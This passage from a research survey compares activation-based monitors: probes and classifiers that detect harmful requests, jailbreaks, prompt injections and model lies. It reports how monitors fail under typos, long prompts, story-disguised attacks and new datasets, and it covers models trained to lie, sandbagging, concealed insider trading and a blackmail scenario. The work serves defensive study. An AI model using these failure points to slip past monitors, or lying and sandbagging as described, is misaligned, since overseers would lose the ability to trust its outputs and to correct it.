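ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.94 but missed about 70% of the harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, which an operator might accept. Similarly, the two fitted directions differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in the share of harmful requests caught at that rate. These shares are rough because only seven or eight of the 750 harmless prompts set the threshold. Perplexity caught less than 5% of harmful requests in every model.

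The two best detectors were dedicated language models that read the text, so a direction does not beat a good text classifier on plain requests. But a direction is much faster, adding about 4 milliseconds to a run that the model makes anyway. The ranking can also change on jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues report that their detector, Latent Guard, was right 75% of the time on one type of fluent jailbreak with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Llorente-Saguer tested no jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether the fitted directions would work on them too.

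Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, which supports the view that models represent harm and refusal separately. Instruction tuning had a larger effect in one model family, Gemma-3, where it rotated the harm direction by 73 degrees. The base model's direction then caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the tuned model, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the tuned model. Learned directions can therefore become outdated between model versions, much as the sign of an entropy trend can.

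Wording remains a concern even without the punctuation. In OLMo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 almost from random initialisation, before the model could have learned what harm is. Rewording the test prompts lowered these early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. The directions for different kinds of harm never merged into one, and the direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest.

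### Comparing detectors on jailbreaks and injections

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, tested scalar and activation-based detectors together on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are attempts to override an application's instructions. Their detector, SALLIE, stores activations from about 65,000 labelled examples. For a new prompt it takes the last token's activation at each of several layers, finds the most similar stored activations and counts how many came from attacks:

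$$p(x) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} \frac{\text{attacks among the } k \text{ nearest at layer } l}{k}$$

Here $L$ is the set of layers and $k$ is between 3 and 11. Similarity means cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so SALLIE is a directional monitor, though it has no fixed direction. It can follow a curved boundary that a linear probe would miss.

The main measure was F1, which combines true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

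$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 score can be misleading here because the test had about 1,550 attacks and only 1,000 harmless inputs. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of $3100/4100$, or about 0.76. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs passed, would be 0.5.

| Detector | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Text jailbreaks missed | Harmless text flagged |
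|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.21 | 0.47 | 99% | 33% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.47 | 0.65 | 17% | 2% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 30% | 0.2% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 20% | 6% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 39% | 0.5% |
| RCS-KCD on Phi-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as judge | 0.93 | 0.94 | 7% | 0% |

The first two columns include attacks delivered as images, which the perplexity filter could not process. Even on text alone, it missed 99% of the jailbreaks and flagged a third of the harmless prompts.

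HiddenDetect and RCS-KCD also use activations, and their results show how much an overall F1 score can leave out. RCS-KCD has a higher F1 than SALLIE on the same model, but it flagged 32% of harmless text. HiddenDetect has a low F1 because it missed most image attacks, but on text it missed fewer jailbreaks than any version of SALLIE and had 2% false positives.

SALLIE's thresholds did not fully carry over to test data either. Azov and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in a validation set, but on Gemma-3, SALLIE flagged 6% of the harmless text in the test. They conclude that operators have to calibrate SALLIE for each model and each kind of input.

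GPT-4.1-Mini, a general language model that judged whether each input was an attack, had the best overall score. It needs no access to the protected model's activations, but every check requires a second model to generate a verdict. SALLIE runs an open model once and generates no text. It is therefore best suited to being a low-compute check before the model answers, with a text-reading judge for inputs where an error would have serious consequences.

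## Deception detectors tested on lies and honest answers with the same words

A text classifier can catch many jailbreaks because the attack is in the prompt, but a lie may give it nothing to detect. Suppose a model answers two hazardous questions with "I do not know the answer." If it can answer the first question but not the second, the first reply is a lie and the second is honest, even though their wording is identical.

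Entropy and confidence may do no better. They catch hallucinations when the model spreads probability across several answers, but a lying model has the right answer available and may still give the false one high probability. Entropy may rise when a model is told to name the wrong capital of a country, because it has many cities to choose from. A stock denial involves no such choice and can be highly probable whether it is true or false.

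### What counts as a lie

Several recent tests use Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. A model's "belief" is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. This definition excludes hallucinations, because a model that gives the same wrong answer without pressure is not contradicting its belief.

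The benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four open models, in seven datasets. In some datasets, the prompt tells the models to lie, for example to convince a user that they are human. In others, they conceal an insider trade or avoid helping with a hazardous question. The last two datasets use models that the benchmark's developers fine-tuned to lie. One of these models learned in training to assume that the user is a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

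EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, objects that this definition leaves out the intention to mislead. In one response that the benchmark labels as a lie, the model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, adds that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Some labels may also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used a language model to recheck Llama's multiple-choice answers to hazardous questions. The recheck contradicted 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. The checking model makes mistakes too, but a perfect detector would probably not get a perfect score on that dataset.

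### From true sentences to strategic deception

Early lie detectors looked for a direction that separates true sentences from false ones, and those trained on affirmative sentences often failed on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to a second dimension. In a simplified version of their account, going from a false affirmative sentence to a true one moves the activation by (1, 1), and going from a false negated sentence to a true one moves it by (1, −1). A probe trained on affirmative sentences learns the direction (1, 1). On negated sentences it sees

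$$(1, 1) \cdot (1, -1) = 0$$

so it cannot distinguish true from false. The direction (1, 0) works for both kinds. The first coordinate carries truth, and the second carries a signal that reverses with polarity, which is whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

The detector uses affirmative and negated sentences to fit one direction to truth and another to polarity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the detector's last step as a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so the finished detector is equivalent to a single direction, although the second dimension was needed to find it. The detector was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more realistic lies.

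Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to strategic deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on situations unlike the training data, including concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was the best of their methods at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text.

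Their best-known result was a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average token score. With the threshold set on averages, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in the role-playing scenarios, down from 96%.

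### A yes/no rule that scores 0.916

The hardest dataset in Liars' Bench asks a model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model is lying if it says no after having already answered the question correctly. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined what detectors respond to on this dataset, which has 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers for Llama-3.3-70B. The benchmark's own linear probe, trained on statements made under instructions to be honest or to deceive, had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

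A rule that ignores the activations and only notes whether the reply denies knowledge does far better. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. With ties counting as half, a yes/no rule has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1 + \frac{125}{139} - \frac{135}{2000}}{2} \approx 0.916$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of lies and honest answers that the rule flags. The rule only recognises denials, so more than half of the replies it flags are honest. A probe that scores about 0.9 on this dataset may be doing the same thing.

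For example, Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way as the benchmark's, but at the middle layer instead of layer 20. It scored 0.936 yet flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

Al Zami and colleagues removed the effect of wording by keeping only replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. Any detector that uses only the reply text has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this set.

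The questions still differ between the two groups, so a detector could score above 0.5 by chance. Al Zami and colleagues therefore scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions and called the range containing the middle 95% of the AUROCs the random band. For the identical replies, the band's upper edge was 0.733. On the full dataset it was 0.926, so some random directions did about as well as the yes/no rule. The shift in activations between claiming and denying knowledge is evidently large enough for many directions to detect.

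### A direction from role-play

Al Zami and colleagues first tested persona directions, which require no labelled lies. They had the model answer 30 questions in each of a set of roles, some deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and some honest, such as a fact checker. Another model judged each answer, and they kept only those that clearly played the role. If $v_p$ is the average activation for role $p$, the persona direction is

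$$d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} v_p - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} v_p$$

where $D$ is the set of deceptive roles and $H$ the set of honest ones. This is a difference-of-means direction computed from roles instead of labelled answers. An earlier version used eight deceptive and seven honest roles. Al Zami and colleagues added four roles that deny knowledge they have, such as a feigned novice, and six honest counterparts.

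The expanded persona direction scored 0.912 on Llama's full knowledge-report dataset but only 0.721 on the identical replies, which is inside the random band. A direction built from only the ten new roles shows why the score dropped. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know the answer, so it was detecting denials.

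Persona directions can also affect what a model discloses. In 27 role-play scenarios, Al Zami and colleagues gave Llama an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the expanded persona direction to the activations lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means full disclosure. Two random directions had no clear effect. But the steered answers also took on the deceptive roles' manner of speaking, so the direction may have lowered disclosure by changing the model's style.

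### A direction for knowing the answer

The second direction is meant to detect whether the model knows an answer it denies knowing. The AI model Claude Opus wrote 60 general questions that Llama could answer and 60 questions about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. Al Zami and colleagues put each question into the benchmark's template and wrote the same denial into the model's reply. The knowledge direction is the average activation on the answerable questions minus the average on the unanswerable ones. Because the replies are identical, the direction cannot come from differences in their wording.

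They repeated the identical-text test on the other three models in the benchmark. For Gemma, only the opening sentence of the replies is identical.

| Model | Lies | Honest replies | Supervised probe | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper edge of random band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 112 | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 | 729 | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
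| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 | 128 | 0.543 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 | 85 | 0.481 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat the random band on Llama and Mistral and narrowly beat it on Qwen. On Gemma it stayed inside the band, though 34 lies are too few to be conclusive. The persona direction was inside the band or within 0.01 of its edge on all four models. The earlier version, without the ten new roles, beat the band on Mistral with a score of 0.784, so persona directions can sometimes pick up more than wording. On Llama, the supervised probe did about as well as the knowledge direction.

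Outside this test, the knowledge direction is sensitive to wording. It scored 0.865 on Llama's full dataset, but only 0.349 after Al Zami and colleagues removed the part of it that responds to denials.

### What the question reveals

Even when the replies are identical, a detector may respond to the question rather than to what the model knows. The lies are replies to questions the model can answer, and the honest denials are replies to questions it can't, so the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty or subject. The answerable and unanswerable questions used to find the knowledge direction also differ, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time.

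EleutherAI ran a similar test without activations. The team found 60 trivia questions that Gemma-3-27B answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it got wrong every time, then paired each question with the same apology for not knowing the answer. Three language model judges separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking only whether a judge could answer the question reached about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can often answer the same questions.

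A score of 0.79 or 0.84 on identical replies doesn't prove that a monitor needs activations. The two experiments used different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. Hazardous questions may also be harder for a judge, since Liars' Bench found that a judge reading the text could not detect the knowledge-report lies. A stronger test would use both the knowledge direction and a judge relying on its own knowledge to score the same set of identical replies.

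The model fine-tuned to hide the user's gender can be tested against a different control, the original model without that fine-tuning. Al Zami and colleagues ran both versions of Llama on the same transcripts. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned version, above the random band's upper limit of 0.824. It scored 0.629 in the original, so the text alone did not explain the result. The same test failed on Mistral, where the score in the fine-tuned version was 0.440.

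### Adding the two directions

Al Zami and colleagues' main detector divides the persona and knowledge scores by their standard deviations on ordinary replies, then adds them with equal weight. Like any weighted sum, this is a single direction, but it can still detect a combination of two properties. Suppose the persona score is 1 for a denial and 0 otherwise, and the knowledge score is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

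| Reply | Denies knowledge | Knows the answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: denies knowledge it has | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest denial | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest claim to know | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie: claims knowledge it lacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 1.5 on the sum catches every false denial, but a false claim to know the answer scores lower than every honest reply. A single direction fails here for the same reason as in the earlier four-state example. The benchmark hardly tests false claims to know the answer, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials.

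Averaged over each model's datasets, the AUROCs at the middle layer were:

| Model | Supervised probe | Sum of the two directions | Persona direction alone | Knowledge direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.778 | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.825 |
| Mistral | 0.766 | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| Gemma | 0.783 | 0.847 | 0.900 | 0.515 |
| Qwen | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.441 | 0.546 |

The sum beat the supervised probe on all four models, though both were near chance on Qwen. Almost all of its lead on Llama came from the insider-trading dataset, where the probe ranked most honest answers above most lies. On Gemma, the persona direction worked better alone than with the knowledge direction added.

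Poor role-playing does not fully explain the failure on Qwen. Qwen at first played its roles convincingly in only 28% of answers. Al Zami and colleagues raised this to 69% by rewriting the prompts, but the persona direction still transferred worse than supervised probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others.

The sum also lost its lead over the supervised probe on other data. On a separate collection of Llama's lies, the probe scored 0.971 and the sum 0.960. On Gemma's, they scored 0.932 and 0.625. On eight datasets from the competition that EleutherAI entered, the probe averaged 0.784 and the sum 0.657. However, the directions need no labelled lies and sometimes transfer better to a new kind of lie.

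None of these detectors would catch most lies at a strict threshold. Even with thresholds set to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, the best detector on any model, the persona direction on Llama, caught 47% of lies. The sum caught 38% on Llama, and no detector caught more than 3% on Qwen.

### Curved boundaries and chosen subspaces

If a lie depends on a relation between coordinates, a more flexible probe should in theory do better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this with a quadratic probe,

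$$f(h) = w \cdot h + h^{\top} W h + b$$

whose middle term can multiply pairs of coordinates. They also tested a probe restricted to Bürger and colleagues' truth and polarity directions. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from another collection of lies and tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets, at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.47, the two-direction probe 0.48 and the quadratic probe 0.42. On the knowledge-report dataset, all three scored between 0.12 and 0.16. In a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe raised the score on that dataset from 0.35 to 0.54, which is still roughly chance level.

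Probes trained on half of each test dataset and scored on the other half averaged 0.93 on Mistral, after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive. The other probes were not trained on examples of the lies they were tested on, so their failure may be due more to their training data than to the shape of the boundary. Because a probe trained on one dataset can learn that dataset's wording, the 0.93 does not prove that activations carry a general sign of lying.

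Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the probe linear and restricted what it could read. They took activations from role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and found the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. Keeping the first 100, they trained probes on different subsets and tested them on other kinds of deception. The results on the two harder test sets were:

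| What the role-play probe could read | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

When Yoo and Skapars used labels from the test set to choose components, about 15 were enough for a probe with weights learned only from role-playing examples to nearly match one trained on that test set. The components therefore contained a signal that transfers, but a probe that could use the whole activation mixed it with features specific to role-play. Choosing the components that the whole-activation probe weighted most heavily did not help.

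An operator facing a new kind of lie has no labels for choosing components. Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model describe what each component seemed to encode and rate how well it would generalise. Choosing components by these ratings closed 78% of the gap to the label-based choice on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. As with Cho and colleagues' correctness probes, the subspace helps by limiting which direction the probe can learn. The evidence comes from one model and one source of training data.

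### Liars whose beliefs were checked

Most of the lies discussed so far came from prompts. A model trained to lie may be harder to catch, but it may also not be lying. If fine-tuning teaches a model to say that the sky is green, the model might now represent that as true, or it might have learned to produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models fine-tuned to lie in earlier work and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

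Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One type reasons that the user is female and then denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks, such as choosing feminine word endings in a French translation. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% to 78% of such cases, depending on the base model.

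Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors that do not use the model's reasoning. The first is a linear probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues'. The second reads the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?" The third follows *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which introduced a detector based on unrelated follow-up questions. For their version, Cooney and colleagues asked 50 such questions and trained a classifier on the difference in log-probability between "yes" and "no".

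| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both kinds of signal got much worse on the models trained to lie. The activation probes kept more of their ability to rank lies above honest answers, but their thresholds no longer separated the two.

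When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, the first probe and the log-probability classifier also scored near chance, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

A fourth detector, a language model judge that read both the reasoning and the answer, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie. The comparison favours the judge because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. The judge also needs reasoning to read. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, the judge scored 0.53 and the linear probe 0.84.

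Detectors that use follow-up questions do not always work better with activations than with log-probabilities. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the 50 log-probability differences with activations from the same answers, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

EleutherAI's competition entry also used an output probability. The team showed the model its own conversation as if another model had written it, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes", a method close to P(True). They combined this with a judge that read the text and, in a few cases, a linear probe. The combination had a mean AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.926 for the judge-based method alone. This self-assessment worked well for Qwen 3.5 27B but not for the Gemma and Nemotron models.

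## How directional monitors hold up in realistic use

Deception probes often fail on lies unlike their training examples. A directional monitor can also fail on a familiar kind of input if the user mistypes a word.

### Typing errors

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after. At the mistyped token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, while its norm hardly changed. For comparison, the last-token activations for two different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B are about 35 degrees apart.

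A turn of 50 degrees moves the tip of the activation by 0.85 times the activation's length, and a linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of the probe's weight vector. Ten tokens after the typo, less than 15% of the turn remains, so a typo in the middle of a long message hardly affects a probe that reads only the last token. Changes at the end of the message affect such a probe much more. Replacing the final question mark with a slash turned the last activation by 26 degrees.

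David and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets. They added an average of 3.3 typing errors per message, mostly near the end. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, but the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would barely have noticed the decline. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance. The test is deliberately harsh, and they do not claim that real users make this combination of errors.

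A more flexible classifier on the same token lost 12.5 points, so the choice of token mattered more than the shape of the boundary. Probes that pool several tokens did much better when the errors were near the end:

| What the probe uses | Points lost, errors near the end | Points lost, every second word mistyped |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
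| Small network on each token, averaged over all | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging across tokens dilutes a local error but helps little when errors are widespread. Probes that learn how to weight tokens, or that pick the highest-scoring ones, can still rely on undamaged tokens.

To reduce the loss in single-token probes, David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, took the activation at its end, and discarded the text before the model replied. The loss fell to 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 for a probe trained on mistyped examples. They tested these probes only in Llama-3.1-8B.

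These errors would have barely changed the norm, but they can affect other scalars more. Misspelled words, for example, are improbable, so they raise a prompt's perplexity and can push a harmless prompt over a filter's threshold.

### New datasets

The 97.4% was measured on prompts from the same 29 datasets that supplied the training examples. When David and colleagues left a dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUROC of their five probe designs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, with no typing errors added. Changing the dataset therefore harmed the ranking far more than the typing errors did.

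Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found larger failures in probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. One probe in Llama-3.1-70B was trained on harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of instructions. It was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from those two datasets but caught only 0.5% of the harmful requests in another collection, HarmBench. It may simply have learned to distinguish questions from instructions.

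To test whether a prompt's form affected the probes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their sentence structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. Alarming words also caused false positives, at a rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

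Training on only two datasets makes this kind of shortcut more likely. The results also come from a fixed threshold, so some of these probes may still have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions kept an AUROC of about 0.98 on a test that included new collections.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combined prompting with probing by adding an instruction to classify the message and giving the probe the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUROC on datasets left out of training by 0.038 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its maximum. An instruction to sort messages into "A" and "B", with no explanation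 of either, did about as well, and naming the real categories helped only at strict thresholds.

A high score on a single attack format can be just as misleading. In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a probe on a model that operates a computer from screenshots distinguished screens with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. It scored as high when the banner contained scrambled text, and it could not reliably tell the malicious banner from the scrambled one.

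### Warnings before an agent acts

Agents act as well as write text, so an operator would like a warning before a harmful action. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi report three failed attempts to get such a warning.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the base model. But at its threshold, it flagged none of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action.

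Researchers wrote an unsafe opening into Llama-3.1-8B's reply and trained probes on the opening's last token. The probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's next behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area didn't improve results on another in five of six pairings.

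The last attempt used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The directions matched recognisable emotions, but comparisons with unrelated directions, such as those for cats and the weather, weakened the evidence that steering worked through emotion specifically. Two versions of the scenario also produced indistinguishable activations until their text first differed, because attention in these models cannot use later tokens. So no monitor, scalar or directional, can predict an action that depends on information the model has not yet received.

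*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much better result for a different kind of prediction. Linear probes on a Qwen2.5-7B agent doing simulated household tasks predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The score stayed above 0.93 after all linear information about the number of steps taken was removed. Predicting failure is easier than predicting which of two actions an agent will choose, because a probe can succeed by detecting that the agent has already lost track of its task.

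### Long prompts at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. They use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute that a language model would need to check the same prompts, because they reuse activations Gemini has already computed.

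The main difficulty was prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. If a probe averages its score over 900,000 tokens, adding 100 to the score of every token in a 90-token harmful request raises the average by only 0.01.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised short attacks missed |
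|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues further tested the probe with the highest ten-token average. It handled long prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but missed twice as many of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories. They could also train an attention probe directly on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

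### The cost of several alarms

The probe that used the highest token scores flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, partly because each extra token was another chance for a false alarm. Running several directional monitors side by side causes the same problem. If $k$ independent alarms each flag 1% of good cases, the share of good cases that set off at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

or 9.6% for ten alarms. To bring the joint rate back to 1%, each alarm may flag only

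$$1 - 0.99^{1/10} \approx 0.1\%$$

of good cases, and this stricter threshold misses more failures. Suppose that an alarm's scores on good cases follow a normal distribution, and that a failure raises the score by three standard deviations. The alarm catches 75% of such failures at a 1% false-positive rate, but 46% at 0.1%.

Real alarms are rarely independent. The joint rate can range from 1%, if all ten flag the same good cases, to 10%, if they never overlap. An operator can measure the overlap on ordinary traffic and set the thresholds to get the joint rate they want.

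Combining the scores before applying a threshold can work much better. Suppose a failure raises all ten scores by one standard deviation each. Ten separate alarms at 0.1% catch about 17% of these failures. The sum of the scores rises by ten, while its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{10}$, so a single threshold on the sum catches 80% at the same joint false-positive rate. The sum loses this advantage when a failure affects only one score, because the other nine add only noise.

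### Probes as the first of two checks

Instead of blocking what a probe flags, an operator can send it to a slower and more accurate classifier. The compute needed for an ordinary prompt is then

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost}_{\text{probe}} + f \times \text{cost}_{\text{classifier}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used this formula at Anthropic. They found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. A two-stage system reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy, but nobody had yet attacked these probes directly.

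Anthropic's later system did face such attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to screen every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a smaller model. For those exchanges, the final score was

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

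Combining the probe with the classifier helped because they made different mistakes. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

If the classifier needs 25% as much compute as the protected model, running it on 5.5% of traffic adds about 1.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total compute overhead of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first version of the system. The new system flagged 0.05% of queries over a month of real traffic. Most research tests use a false-positive rate of 1%, which is 20 times higher, so a probe that does well in those tests may still be too imprecise to block traffic alone.

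Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, there would still be a 12% chance or so of finding one or none. The new system clearly costs less to run, but this comparison alone does not establish that it is safer.

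A two-stage system also misses any attack that the probe fails to escalate, because the classifier never examines it. Google's version uses the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low, and sends only the cases in between, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its measured error was lower than either detector's alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

### Seven directions during fine-tuning

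Directional monitors can also track a model during training. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*.

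They computed difference-of-means directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The examples came from prompts that told the model to show each trait or its opposite. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. The drift along trait $t$ at checkpoint $k$ is

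$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right) \cdot d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the trait's direction and $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average activation before fine-tuning. A regression model then used the seven drifts to predict the share of misaligned answers, and the monitor flagged any checkpoint with a prediction above 6%. On 468 checkpoints from datasets left out of calibration, 217 of them dangerous, the results were:

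| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, weighted sum | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the whole drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

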